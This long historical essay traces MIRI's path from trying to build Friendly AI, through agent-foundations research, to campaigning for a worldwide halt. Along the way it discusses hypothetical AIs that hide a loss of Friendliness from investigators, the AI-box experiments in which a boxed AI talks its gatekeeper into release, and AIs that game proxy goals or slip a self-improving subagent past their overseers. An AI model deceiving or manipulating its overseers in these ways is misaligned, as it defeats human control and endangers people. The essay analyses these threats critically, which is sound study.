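An AI that lost its Friendliness might realise that its best strategy was to pretend nothing had happened. Yudkowsky therefore proposed a "flight recorder", which would save every input and every change to the code so that investigators could reconstruct the AI's exact state at any moment. They could then search for the point when it first thought of hiding something. To avoid detection, the AI would have to get past both the tools people had at the time and any better ones they invented later.

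This is a clever idea, but he acknowledged that checking the complete history of a three-year-old AI might take another three years. It is also much more useful for discovering a deception afterwards than for preventing the damage. If an AI really could become superintelligent in a few hours, investigators would have no time to play back the recording.

In a "controlled ascent," an AI that began improving itself too quickly was supposed to pause so that the programmers could check its goals and finish teaching it. The pause was especially important if the rapid improvement began while the AI was still stupid, since Yudkowsky doubted that any amount of training could then make its Friendliness last. But the pause would work only if the AI's goals still led it to obey. The programmers would also have to be willing to wait, though they believed that a war fought with nanotechnology might be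 only a few years away.

Yudkowsky didn't think that locking the AI up was a substitute for making it benevolent. In two experiments in 2002, he played an AI in an imaginary box and tried to persuade a human "gatekeeper" by text to let it out. According to Timelines, both gatekeepers did. Two volunteers in a role-playing game prove very little about trained guards with real lives at stake, and Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret, so nobody else could judge how he had done it. Still, the security of a box depends partly on whether its guard can be persuaded to open it.

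### Early objections

Sceptics told Yudkowsky that any short definition of Friendliness would have a disastrous loophole. In their example, an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, turns the whole solar system into a computer to do it. Yudkowsky replied that the story frightens people only because everyone who hears it recognises that this is unfriendly, and that if people can recognise this, an AI could learn to as well. This is a good answer to the claim that Friendliness is impossible to describe. But an AI that cares only about the proof won't stop because it recognises the problem, so its builders would still have to make it want to be Friendly.

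Others objected that no truly Friendly AI would take so much power. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky answered that they were confusing physical power with social power. Humans evolved a tendency to abuse power, so we have learned to stop anyone from getting too much of it. An AI without that tendency could have the ability to control everything and still choose not to interfere. He may be right that such an AI is possible, but the limits we place on powerful people also protect us from those who mean well and make mistakes, and Yudkowsky expected his programmers to make many mistakes.

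He had a harder time with researchers who wanted to create AI by evolution, which he thought was inefficient and unsafe. His first advice was not to do it. But he admitted that such projects were popular with academics and might have ten times as much money and hardware as their rivals. If the researchers went ahead anyway, he suggested having the AIs screen each new generation for damage to Friendliness. A quick check would use a tenth of the available computing power, and a thorough one would use all of it. If the thorough check ever caught something the quick one had missed, the researchers should stop the whole experiment.

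He reasoned that the quick check would fail perhaps a thousand times before both failed together, so there would be plenty of warning. This is true if the two checks tend to miss different things. If they share a blind spot, a dangerous change could get past both the first time, and a long record without warnings would make everybody overconfident.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed that machines learn to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language, and value human happiness above everything else. In 2003, he argued that the institute's guidelines defined Friendliness too vaguely and ignored politics. He thought the public needed to regulate AI through democratic governments, because otherwise wealthy and powerful groups would build machines that served their own interests.

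Yudkowsky later replied that a machine trained to value smiling faces might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of them. Hibbard found this absurd, since a superintelligent machine would surely know the difference between a person and a picture. Yudkowsky had the better argument. The AI in the hospital also knows the difference between pain and complaints, but what it does depends on which of them its goal refers to.

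Hibbard's argument about politics was stronger. The institute's answer to bad regulation was to trust the engineers. *Creating Friendly AI* tells them to build a machine that is sensitive to what its programmers intended, but it gives everyone else no way to make sure those programmers are the right people.

### What would humanity want?

Yudkowsky addressed part of this problem in "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", which Timelines dates to about May 2004, when it was titled "Collective Volition". He proposed that the AI be guided by a prediction about the whole human race rather than by its programmers' intentions. It would try to work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were, and then help bring that about.

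In the paper's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box B would do him a favour, because he would have asked for it if he had known. Working out what he would have asked for is the "extrapolated" part of the idea. It is easy to accept here because Fred has only one fact wrong and will thank you as soon as he opens the box.

The problem gets harder when the AI predicts that someone's values would change. Suppose Fred wants revenge on his brother, but would forgive him after thinking about it for ten years. An AI that acts on this prediction goes against what Fred wants now for the sake of something he doesn't want yet. Part of Yudkowsky's answer was that the AI should also consider how people would want their wishes to be extrapolated. If Fred would hate to have a machine overrule him for his own good, the AI should take that into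 account.

"Coherent" refers to agreement among people. The AI would act where most of humanity's extrapolated wishes agreed, and hold back where they conflicted or where it couldn't predict them with any confidence. It would need more agreement to change something than to leave it alone. Yudkowsky hoped people would also have less reason to fight over who built the AI, because the builders' wishes would count no more than anyone else's.

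The builders would still have a lot of influence because they would choose how the extrapolation worked. One method might give Fred ten years to think alone, while another might have him spend those years arguing with his neighbours, and he could become a different person under each. Humanity might also never agree on anything important, however long it thought, and nobody knew how to write such a program. As a last precaution, Yudkowsky considered letting one person look at the predicted result and veto it, but that person would be deciding the fate of the world and might not understand what they were seeing.

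Like the Shiva-Singularity, the proposal relied on Yudkowsky's appeal to what human beings would think if they were much wiser. In the *Principles*, he accepted whatever a superintelligence decided because perhaps we would agree with it if we understood. Under "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", the AI would have to work out whether we really would agree *before* it did anything.

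## Why did the institute stop trying to build the AI itself?

When Yudkowsky wrote "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" in 2004, he had already decided that he wasn't ready to build the machine it described. He explained why in September 2008, in a series of autobiographical posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. He referred to his past selves by year, as "Eliezer1997" or "Eliezer2001", and criticized all of them harshly.

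He warned readers not to rely too heavily on these recollections. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he wrote that he remembered the important events but wasn't sure of their order or the years they happened. People who had been there had already corrected him once, and he couldn't stand to reread his old writing. He was also using the story to teach readers how to admit a mistake, so his change of mind may look tidier in the posts than it was at the time.

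### The proof that it couldn't go wrong

In *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008), Yudkowsky describes what he liked to call a formal argument for his early belief in super-ethical machines. He reasoned that either some things really are right, or life is meaningless and nothing is. If nothing is right, no outcome is better than any other, so that possibility can't count against any plan.

Suppose the probability that some things really are right is *p*, and that in this case a superintelligence would do *V* worth of good. Building one is then worth *pV* + (1 − *p*) × 0. This is positive however small *p* is, so you should build one. This also seemed to mean that nobody had a legitimate reason to fight over who built it.

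In 2000 it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. This replaces the zero with a negative number. If *p* is 50%, *V* is 10, and people rate being killed for nothing at −50, building the AI is worth 5 − 25, or −20.

Yudkowsky could answer that if nothing is right, it isn't right to respect people's preferences either. But anyone with this preference would still have a motive to oppose his project and support another one. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute and would presumably rather not die in either case. Yudkowsky felt that someone who helps you out of kindness shouldn't end up regretting it. So he began working out what "fallback" morality a programmer could give an AI in case it found none for itself.

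He saw this as a small patch on an otherwise perfect theory. If his memory is right, Friendly AI began partly as a courtesy to the institute's main donor. It probably also began after the institute did, since Atkins was already funding the institute. That would fit MIRI's account that the founders set out simply to reach superintelligence quickly.

### A science fiction story

The patch became *Creating Friendly AI*, but by his own account Yudkowsky still didn't really believe the AI could turn out badly. In 2001 he thought of Friendliness as a precaution. He wasn't sure a superintelligence could want to turn everything within reach into paperclips.

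He says he stopped doubting it because of a science fiction story he never finished. Earlier in 2002 he had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, since both produce complicated designs but by very different methods. The story involved an imaginary physical effect that forced a particular outcome by arranging the past to produce it. Like intelligence and natural selection, this effect made the future come out one way rather than another, though it wasn't a mind and hadn't evolved.

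With three examples, he could see that each was what he called an "optimization process", meaning anything that steers the future into a narrow region of what is possible. An AI does this with a model of which actions lead to which outcomes, and a "utility function" that scores the outcomes. Making the model more accurate doesn't change the scores. With a different utility function, the same AI would steer just as skilfully towards a different outcome.

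This removed the second step of the founding argument. Yudkowsky had preferred AI to nanotechnology because an intelligence can have a conscience, and he had assumed that a great enough intelligence would have one. He now thought a programmer would have to put the conscience into the utility function.

He also worked out what the goal system he had designed in the 1990s would have done. He concluded that it would have wiped out humanity and turned everything it could reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. He doesn't explain why, but this makes sense for a machine that is waiting to discover its purpose. It would collect whatever might be useful for any purpose, and if there was no purpose to discover, it would keep collecting.

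### "I'm not ready"

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, writes that in late 2002 he realised he had to stop and admit that he didn't yet know how to build a safe AI. He found this hard partly because of status. Researchers respected people who had code, or who said they would write some once they had funding, and there was no recognised position for somebody who intended to build an AI but was still working out how. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who wanted to build human-level machines, replied in the comments that this already had an ordinary name, "theoretical AI research", and that plenty of academics did it.

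The post also describes Yudkowsky's careful arguments for pressing on at full speed despite the risk of a fundamental mistake. Mostly, he had argued that his project was better than the other AI projects and that AI was better than a war fought with nanotechnology. In 2002 he decided that he couldn't judge from such comparisons whether his AI would work. "I was not being graded on a curve," he wrote, and the best available project could still kill everybody.

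He thought other researchers made the same mistake. They would tell him that if he delayed to work on safety, somebody careless would build the AI first. He suspected that they really feared being beaten, but didn't really fear killing six billion people by accident. He admitted that it is unsafe to say what other people are thinking, but said he "used to say things like that" himself.

The little evidence from the time fits this account fairly well. The institute cancelled its programming language, Flare, in 2003. But Yudkowsky was still looking for programmers that April, so he hadn't given up on building an AI. He had put it off until he understood the problem.

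### Why a small mistake looked fatal

In 2001, Yudkowsky expected the programmers to get many things wrong and the AI to help fix them. He later became much less tolerant of errors in the AI's goals. He explained why in an October 2013 discussion, published as Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). The others present were Luke Muehlhauser, who by then ran the institute; Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell; and two scientists, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. Amodei later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

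Yudkowsky's first point was that an AI can correct its beliefs but not its values. If it believes that things fall upwards, it will make bad predictions and notice. "Reality bites back," as he put it. If somebody changes a tenth of its utility function, no observation will contradict the new part, and the AI can't use the other nine-tenths to detect that anything is wrong.

He also thought that getting most of human values right might be worth very little, a claim he called the fragility of value. Muehlhauser gave the example of an AI that protects everything we care about except consciousness. The result would be worth nothing, rather than 99% as much as getting everything right, because nobody would be there to experience it.

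A self-improving AI would also rewrite itself many times. If each rewrite had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of damaging its goals, the chance of damage would be about 63% after a thousand rewrites and more than 99% after five thousand. Yudkowsky therefore wanted something close to a mathematical proof at the core of the process, so that the risk didn't build up with every change. The proofs would be about how the AI reasoned and changed itself, because he considered the outside world too uncertain to prove anything about.

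Yudkowsky thought testing wouldn't be enough, because conditions change when the AI becomes more powerful. He imagined an AI that has made its users happy thousands of times, always by making them smile. Once it can produce smiles directly, it covers everything in smiling faces. Steinhardt and Amodei objected that an AI that understood happiness so poorly would never have become that powerful. Yudkowsky answered that the AI had understood the difference between happiness and smiles all along, and that the programmers had misunderstood its goal.

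Steinhardt's better objection was that the world changes all the time, so an AI whose behaviour broke down whenever conditions changed would fail long before it became dangerous, giving the programmers some warning. Yudkowsky granted that ordinary changes and the jump to superintelligence posed fundamentally similar problems, but he expected the jump to change many things at once that nobody had been able to test. His reply is more convincing the more sudden you expect the jump to be.

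Amodei thought the real disagreement was about transparency, meaning how easily programmers could look inside an AI and see what it was trying to do. Yudkowsky agreed that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier to achieve than he thought. But he felt they also disagreed about other things, possibly including the fragility of value.

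All of this made safety a much larger share of the work than Yudkowsky had guessed in 2001. By 2008 he no longer thought of safety as a separate part of the AI. He told a commenter on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI." In 2013 he expected a tenth of the effort to go into specifying the goals and nine-tenths into making the rest of the AI keep to them as it improved itself. On that estimate, a careful project had little chance of keeping up with careless ones unless it started many years ahead.

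### Conferences, a blog and somebody else's AI

The institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. According to Timelines, it gave talks at Stanford and elsewhere that year on the risks of AI, and Yudkowsky wrote two chapters for an academic book about global catastrophes. Peter Thiel joined its board of advisers in February 2006, and in May the institute held the first Singularity Summit, a conference at Stanford that became an annual event.

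In 2007 the institute changed the statement of purpose on its tax return for the first time. The later changes are easier to compare side by side:

| Years | Purpose on the tax return, according to Timelines |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | Create a Friendly, self-improving AI |
| 2007–2009 | Develop "safe, stable and self-modifying" general AI, support new research, and foster a research community |
| 2010–2012 | Develop "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI, foster a research community, and improve humanity's chances of surviving new technology |
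| 2013–2015 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, through research, publicity and advice, and "as necessary" by building one |

In the 2007 version, the institute is still developing an AI, and for a while it was paying for one. The institute made Goertzel its director of research that year, and in 2008 its grant helped found his open-source project OpenCog. His company Novamente donated code and designs to the project, and eleven interns worked on it that summer with money from Google. Yudkowsky's own institute was therefore sponsoring Goertzel, who wanted to go ahead, when Yudkowsky published his posts about the folly of going ahead without understanding the problem.

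But Tyler Emerson, the executive director, left in early 2009, the institute lost interest in OpenCog, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010. That October, in *What Would It Take to Move Rapidly* (Goertzel, 2010), he was still looking for funding. He had a 900-page design, a software framework, and a team that he thought could build an "AGI toddler" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can learn more or less anything a person can).

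Yudkowsky meanwhile wrote about rationality. He had hoped since 2003 that this writing would attract the right programmers. In February 2009 he started the website LessWrong with his posts from Overcoming Bias. He also began a long Harry Potter fan fiction, which introduced several of the institute's larger donors to its work.

By August 2011 the institute had no plan to write an AI, at least in the near future. Its *Strategic Plan* (2011) has three main strategies: solve open problems in the theory of Friendly AI, attract more people and money, and run the organisation better. The Summit drew about a thousand people and was starting to make a profit. The institute wanted to look for researchers at mathematical olympiads and programming contests, and to hand its rationality training over to a separate organisation, which became the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR).

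Singularity University, a separate organisation that ran courses on new technology, then bought the Summit in December 2012. The institute also agreed to change its name, because people kept confusing the two organisations, and on 30 January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In April, Muehlhauser announced that it would do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. It had already held a week-long workshop in November 2012 on logic, probability and "reflection" (a system's ability to reason about itself).

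### What the critics said

Yudkowsky's critics disagreed about how dangerous AI was, but several told him that nobody would learn how to make an AI safe by thinking about it in advance.

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, argued in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete design for an AI would probably miss important things. He also thought that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so the institute was unlikely to be first and its work was unlikely to matter. Yudkowsky replied that researchers had to put their rivals and "the ticking clock" out of their minds before they could see what the problem demanded. This is good advice for thinking clearly, but it doesn't answer Legg's objection that the solution would probably arrive too late to be useful.

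Another commenter asked whether, if building a Friendly AI was so much harder than Yudkowsky had thought, it might be better to make people smarter first and let them work on it. The commenter quoted a December 2002 message in which Yudkowsky said he would be happy to see research organisations try this, and would offer them his ideas if anyone put up at least $100 million a year. He also wrote that humanity wasn't paying enough attention to support such projects, and that computers kept getting faster in the meantime. He seems to have stayed with AI partly because it was the cheapest option.

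Hanson doubted the institute's whole picture of the future. In a long online debate in late 2008, he and Yudkowsky argued about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that one small group would outpace everyone else. Hanson expected progress to come from many groups building on each other's work, as it usually does in an economy. If he was right, a secret team couldn't take over the future, so the institute had less reason to fear such a team or to become one.

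Goertzel published his objections in October 2010, a few months after leaving. He gave the name "Scary Idea" to the claim that anyone who built an advanced AI without first proving it safe would very probably end the human race. He said he had never seen a convincing argument for it. He agreed that the ethics of AI mattered a great deal, but wanted to build simple early systems and study how they behaved.

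Karnofsky's criticism had more effect on the institute, for better or worse, because GiveWell's opinion mattered to donors. He had first talked to the staff in February 2011 and learned that they were planning a "Persistent Problems Group" to review the evidence on subjects such as diet. In May 2012 he explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) why GiveWell wouldn't recommend the institute. He hoped it would lose support if it couldn't answer him or change, and thought this would be good for its mission.

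His main technical objection was to an AI that acts on its own to maximise a utility function. He thought such an AI would be extremely dangerous even if its makers had tried to make it Friendly, because they would probably have made a mistake somewhere. He asked why people wouldn't build a "tool" instead, like Google Maps, which works out a route and shows it to you but leaves the driving to you.

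Yudkowsky answered, and repeated in the 2013 conversation, that people would follow a sufficiently clever tool's advice without understanding it. Suppose you ask the tool to design a laboratory machine that will cure malaria. The design works, but it includes a small self-improving AI because that was an efficient solution. The tool hasn't hidden the AI, but it has labelled it a "malaria curing efficiency modulator", and nobody has read all the documentation. Amodei replied that you could ask the tool to predict what would happen with and without each part, and the difference would show up. Yudkowsky thought that a question-answering machine with no goals at all might be safe, but that it would take fifty years longer to develop than a Friendly AI.

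Karnofsky accepted this as a good argument against tool AI. He still thought the institute's work was misdirected, because researchers could study these problems better once they had more advanced AIs to experiment on.

Karnofsky had also criticised the organisation, which had few impressive endorsements and, he thought, too little self-doubt for the size of its claims. Muehlhauser accepted much of this, and many people credit him with making the institute more professional. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that grew out of GiveWell and that Karnofsky went on to lead, later became a major donor. It had given MIRI more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's entry on the institute.

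### Was the problem too hard, or the institute too small?

Yudkowsky says he stopped because he discovered that his design would have killed everyone. This is probably the main reason. The story made him look foolish, and he says he lost status by saying he wasn't ready to write code, so he had little to gain by inventing it. But he also had a habit of changing his conclusions and staying just as confident. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, an essay about how far people should trust his forecasts, collects dramatic and seemingly overconfident predictions from each stage of his career. In 1997 he was sure that a superintelligence would be good, and five years later he was sure that a carelessly built one would be fatal. The argument about utility functions shows that the first belief was wrong, but the claim that every small error is fatal depends on much more debatable claims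 about sudden jumps and fragile values.

The institute couldn't have afforded to build the AI on the scale of the original plan anyway. In 2009 it lost $118,803 to theft by former employees, more than the goal of its big fundraiser three years earlier. In its 2011 plan, it hoped for an extra $500,000 a year to pay for two more full-time researchers, a summer programme and some prizes. It also wanted lines of credit because it kept running short of cash for expenses such as payroll.

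The institute never assembled a large team of programmers because it lacked money, but that doesn't explain why Yudkowsky stopped wanting a team to begin work. In 2000 he had even less money, yet he was eager to start and believed a small group might succeed.

There is much less evidence that anyone at the institute came to think that a small private group *shouldn't* build a superintelligence. Critics had said so since at least 2003, when Bill Hibbard called for democratic control. But when Karnofsky asked in 2013 what the institute was for, Yudkowsky said that civilisation wasn't dealing with Friendly AI and described the mission as "just go do it". He allowed that the project didn't have to be in "MIRI's basement", but said its members had to have shared his level of concern from the start, and he didn't know of any other group that qualified.

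The institute turned to mathematics in 2013 for separate reasons. Yudkowsky wanted to solve the problem because nobody else would. Muehlhauser agreed, and he also thought that technical problems attracted cleverer people than strategy questions did and that academics took them more seriously. Other organisations, including CFAR and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, had taken over much of the institute's earlier work.

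### When did the building plan end?

Writers have given at least three dates, and each of them depends on what you count as giving up.

Wikipedia's article on MIRI says the institute began to focus on identifying and managing AI risks in 2005, after moving to California. This fairly describes how its staff spent their time. But the institute's 2005 tax return still gave its purpose as creating a Friendly AI, and it could hold conferences and still intend to build one later.

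The case for 2007 rests on the new wording in that year's return. It is the weakest of the three cases because the new purpose was still to develop a self-modifying AI, and the institute was about to fund OpenCog.

By 2013 the institute had changed its name, sold its conference and started a research programme in mathematics. Its new statement of purpose kept the option of building a superintelligence "as necessary" until at least 2015, though the new name alone might suggest that it had given up on the Singularity. Studying the mathematics of self-improving AI also brought the staff closer to the original project than the years of summits and blogging had.

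The end of the attempt itself is better dated to late 2002 or 2003, when Yudkowsky decided he wasn't ready and the institute cancelled Flare. After that, apart from the two or three years of OpenCog, nobody there was trying to write the AI. For at least another decade, though, they still intended to write it, or intended that someone like them should. A later mission, quoted on the EA Forum, was to make AI systems safer "when they are developed", and it no longer specified who would develop them.

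### Somebody else would still build it

That phrase also shows that the institute's staff were as sure as ever of the founding argument's claim that somebody would build a superintelligence, though they no longer expected to build the first one themselves.

If anything, the change of mind made this belief more frightening. In 2000, Yudkowsky would have wished a rival who built AI first well as a fellow Singularitarian, but after 2002 he thought almost any rival who succeeded would kill everybody. He didn't expect many of them to recognize the danger and stop. *Above-Average AI Scientists* (Yudkowsky, 2008) discusses a creationist who had a funded project to create a human-level AI. Yudkowsky wrote that someone who thinks he knows how to build a mind won't stop to consider that his creationism might make him unsuited to the job.

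Muehlhauser told Open Philanthropy that the easiest and fastest route to human-level AI was probably "some massive kluge" of machine learning and narrower programs, which nobody would have designed for safety. Yudkowsky didn't believe that Friendliness could be added to such a system at the end, so he had little hope of making a reckless project safe by giving it some useful theorems in thirty years' time. He was a poor judge of which methods would win. In the same conversation, he suggested that neural networks had lost, and Steinhardt told him that they were "the hottest thing around".

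By now he welcomed anything that gave him more time. Amodei had heard him say that making science work better might be harmful, because it would speed up AI more than it sped up Friendly AI. In 1999 and 2000 he had wanted to bring the date forward by a decade. But he still didn't think anyone could push it back very far. In a later *Scientific American* interview, "AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins", he said he couldn't think of any law he could reasonably decree that would delay AI for long.

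Muehlhauser mentioned the alternative once in the 2013 conversation, saying that a number of safer and slower approaches would open up "if we get to convince the whole world to stop building AI". Nobody took this up as a proposal, and within about a minute they were discussing whether a superintelligence that didn't believe in the number 17 could be built in two hundred years.

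## Why did it later turn from research to campaigning for a halt?

In 2013, Muehlhauser mentioned in passing that the world might be convinced to stop building AI. Over the next ten years, MIRI tried mathematics and then a mostly secret programme of software and theory, and its leaders lost hope that any of this work would be ready in time. By 2023, MIRI's main aim was to convince the world to stop.

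### Looking for a theory of reliable machines

Nate Soares, a former Google engineer who later ran the institute, and his colleague Benya Fallenstein set out the mathematical programme in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014). They called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. At the institute, "alignment" gradually replaced "Friendliness" as the name of the problem.

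They didn't think testing could show that such a system was safe. In one experiment they describe, researchers used simulated evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The process turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio, which picked up signals from nearby computers and amplified them. The radio met the target in a way nobody had thought to rule out, and a more intelligent system would presumably find stranger ways to meet its own.

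They wanted a theory like the one behind computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could do it, by following the tree of possible moves and working backwards from the results. The full tree is far too big to build, but it defines what a practical chess program has to approximate. Nobody had an equivalent description of general intelligence.

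The closest thing was a model of learning that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. A learner sees a string of ones and zeros and predicts the next digit. It considers every computer program that could have produced the string so far and gives shorter programs more weight. A program *n* bits long gets a weight of 2^−*n*, so one that is ten bits longer starts out about a thousand times less credible. But Solomonoff's learner is outside the world it is learning about. A real AI runs on a computer inside that world, where somebody can unplug it, and it has to reason about a universe that contains itself. Soares and Fallenstein asked what the right model would be for a learner like that, and had no answer.

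Specifying goals was similarly difficult. Suppose you want an AI to make as much diamond as possible, and you define diamond as carbon atoms in a certain arrangement. If the AI then discovers quantum physics, it has to work out which parts of its new theory correspond to the carbon atoms in your definition. People do this without noticing, but nobody knew how to write down a procedure for it.

The institute chose problems that AI researchers were unlikely to solve in their ordinary work and that people couldn't safely hand over to a machine. For instance, while people could let an AI improve computer vision, they couldn't trust it to design a safeguard against deception if it had a reason to deceive them.

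The programme's best-known result is logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved yet. Before you calculate the trillionth digit of pi, it seems reasonable to give each possible digit a 10% chance, but ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this because it assumes you already know every consequence of what you believe. The method was far from anything an engineer could use, and Soares later wrote that machine-learning researchers weren't using it and weren't supposed to.

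### The secret programme

Soares (2018), in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, written with other staff, called the aim of the research "deconfusion", which he defined roughly as becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. For example, at ten he was puzzled that eight plus infinity is still infinity, and the best mathematicians of 1700 would have been no less confused. By twenty he was no longer puzzled, because other people had worked out better concepts that he could simply learn.

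Soares also listed some confused things people said about AI in 1998, including that a machine smart enough to kill us would be smart enough to see that it shouldn't. He didn't mention that his own institute was founded on more or less this belief.

The 2018 update announced new research that would involve writing software, alongside the existing mathematical work. Almost all modern AI relies on gradient descent, in which a computer adjusts millions or billions of numbers a little at a time until the system performs well. This works without anyone understanding what the numbers mean. Soares, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein each had ideas for a different foundation for AI that programmers could understand and direct from the start. They didn't expect these approaches to compete with ordinary machine learning on speed or cost.

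Outsiders learned very little else, because MIRI had decided to keep most of its results private unless it saw a specific safety benefit in releasing them. Soares gave two examples to show why this was a hard decision. Interval arithmetic, a way of calculating that keeps track of rounding errors, makes programs more trustworthy but never faster, so its inventor could safely publish it. Probability theory can't classify a picture of a cat on its own, but the inventors of modern machine learning relied on it heavily. Nobody could tell in advance which of the two a theory of alignment would resemble, and if it resembled probability theory, publishing it might help careless people build a superintelligence sooner.

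He also reported that researchers thought more freely in private. But he admitted that MIRI would find it harder to recruit, get useful criticism and show donors what they were paying for. He expected MIRI to face most of these problems in full.

Soares was just as firm that the institute wasn't trying to influence anybody. He thought that plenty of other groups were doing outreach and that MIRI was better at research.

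The research continued in its original form for about two more years. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He knew it was moving too slowly, given how soon he thought somebody might build a human-level AI, but he didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the theory behind it was wrong. Some staff left, while others stayed and tried to rescue it.

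This was an unusually frank admission from an organisation that had spent more than $7 million that year. But MIRI had published so little of the work that nobody outside could tell which of the three explanations was right, or whether another group should try again. Even if the research had succeeded, someone would still have had to persuade companies that were doing very well with gradient descent to switch to something slower.

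The failure didn't make MIRI any keener on other people's ideas. Its leaders remained pessimistic about nearly every alignment proposal they had seen.

### From despair to TIME magazine

In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. On April Fools' Day 2022 he published a post, framed as a joke but meant seriously, announcing that MIRI had adopted a new strategy of "death with dignity". He thought humanity would almost certainly fail, so he suggested that people judge their work by how much it improved the odds rather than by whether it would save the world.

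He measured dignity in the logarithm of the odds of survival, so each doubling of the odds counts the same. Raising humanity's chances from 0.1% to 0.2% is then worth about as much as raising them from 33% to 50%. This is a strange way to count lives, because the second improvement saves over a hundred times as many people on average. It makes more sense as advice for keeping up morale when every option looks hopeless.

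That June, in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", he set out his reasons for expecting the worst. A central one was that people would have to align a dangerously powerful AI on their first serious attempt, because if they failed, nobody would survive to try again.

Neither essay was part of a campaign for a halt. But ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in 2023 people who had never heard of MIRI began asking whether AI might kill them. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected scientists in the field, publicly said they were worried. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

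In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote an article for TIME that called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs (the long computations that produce an AI model), with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wrote that governments should track every advanced chip sold and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country that had not joined the ban was building one. He thought preventing extinction by AI should take priority even over preventing a nuclear war.

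According to Stewart, who writes the institute's newsletter, the TIME article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and led to worried questions at a White House press briefing. That December, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended a Senate forum on AI risk, for which he had prepared a written statement (Bourgon, 2023). Senator Chuck Schumer opened the forum by asking everyone for their probability of doom. This probably encouraged the people at MIRI who had spent twenty years trying to get others to take that question seriously.

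### The two reasons

MIRI changed its strategy during 2023 and explained the change in January 2024. It had become more pessimistic about anybody solving alignment in time. It had also become more hopeful that governments might agree to a halt, though only compared with the very little hope it had before.

The first reason is partly that the research might not be finished in time. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in the autumn of 2023, half expected human-level AI within nine years. The average was 14.6 years, raised by one answer of 52. A research programme that might need several decades isn't much use on that schedule unless somebody delays human-level AI.

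The evidence for the second reason is weaker. A popular article and a friendly reception in the Senate show that people will listen, but not that rival governments will sign a treaty and keep to it. MIRI more or less conceded this. "Policy efforts like this seem very unlikely to save us," Bourgon wrote, but every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to do so.

The institute's decision to campaign for a halt followed from how bad it thought going ahead would be. With the figures Yudkowsky used against relinquishment in 2001, a ban needed about a 78% chance of working to be worth attempting. Suppose instead that going ahead carries a 95% risk of extinction and a failed ban raises it to 99%. Then a ban is worth attempting if its chance of working is above about 4%. Yudkowsky reached a different conclusion by the same arithmetic because he had changed his mind about what would happen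 if people went ahead.

One MIRI staff member disagreed in a footnote to the January update, arguing that over the medium and long term the institute was better at research than at politics. This person expected to do more good by giving AI companies and scientific advisers solid technical evidence than by hoping for strong regulation within three years.

The communications strategy followed in May. MIRI wanted to convince the major powers "to shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide" (frontier systems are the most capable at any given time). Until governments were ready to do that, it asked for an "off switch", meaning the laws, chip controls and procedures they would need if they later decided to halt development.

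Several people had told Gretta Duleba, who ran MIRI's communications team, to be more diplomatic. She replied that other groups were already doing that, and that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private. She also thought that audiences could tell when someone was trying to manage their reactions. Her best argument was that compromise doesn't work when the demand is a halt. If a senator agrees to half the money you want for a bridge, you can build a cheaper bridge, but a law that stops half the projects capable of killing everybody leaves the other half running.

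### What MIRI wants governments to do

Yudkowsky and Soares took the case to the public in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a passage quoted by MIRI (2025), they claim that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like today's understanding. This leaves open that people might build one safely if they learned much more first.

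The institute's governance team had already compared four options in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). Governments might leave AI mostly alone, as they do now. The United States might race to build a superintelligence and dominate the world. Rival countries might hold each other back by threatening sabotage. Or countries might build an off switch and agree to halt. The team thought that every option except the last carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

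MIRI published a draft treaty alongside the book, and followed it with a longer draft agreement that November. Under the longer agreement, the United States and China would lead a group of countries that limits the computation anyone may use to train an AI to 10^24 operations. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need monitoring, and people could keep using existing AI systems that were safe.

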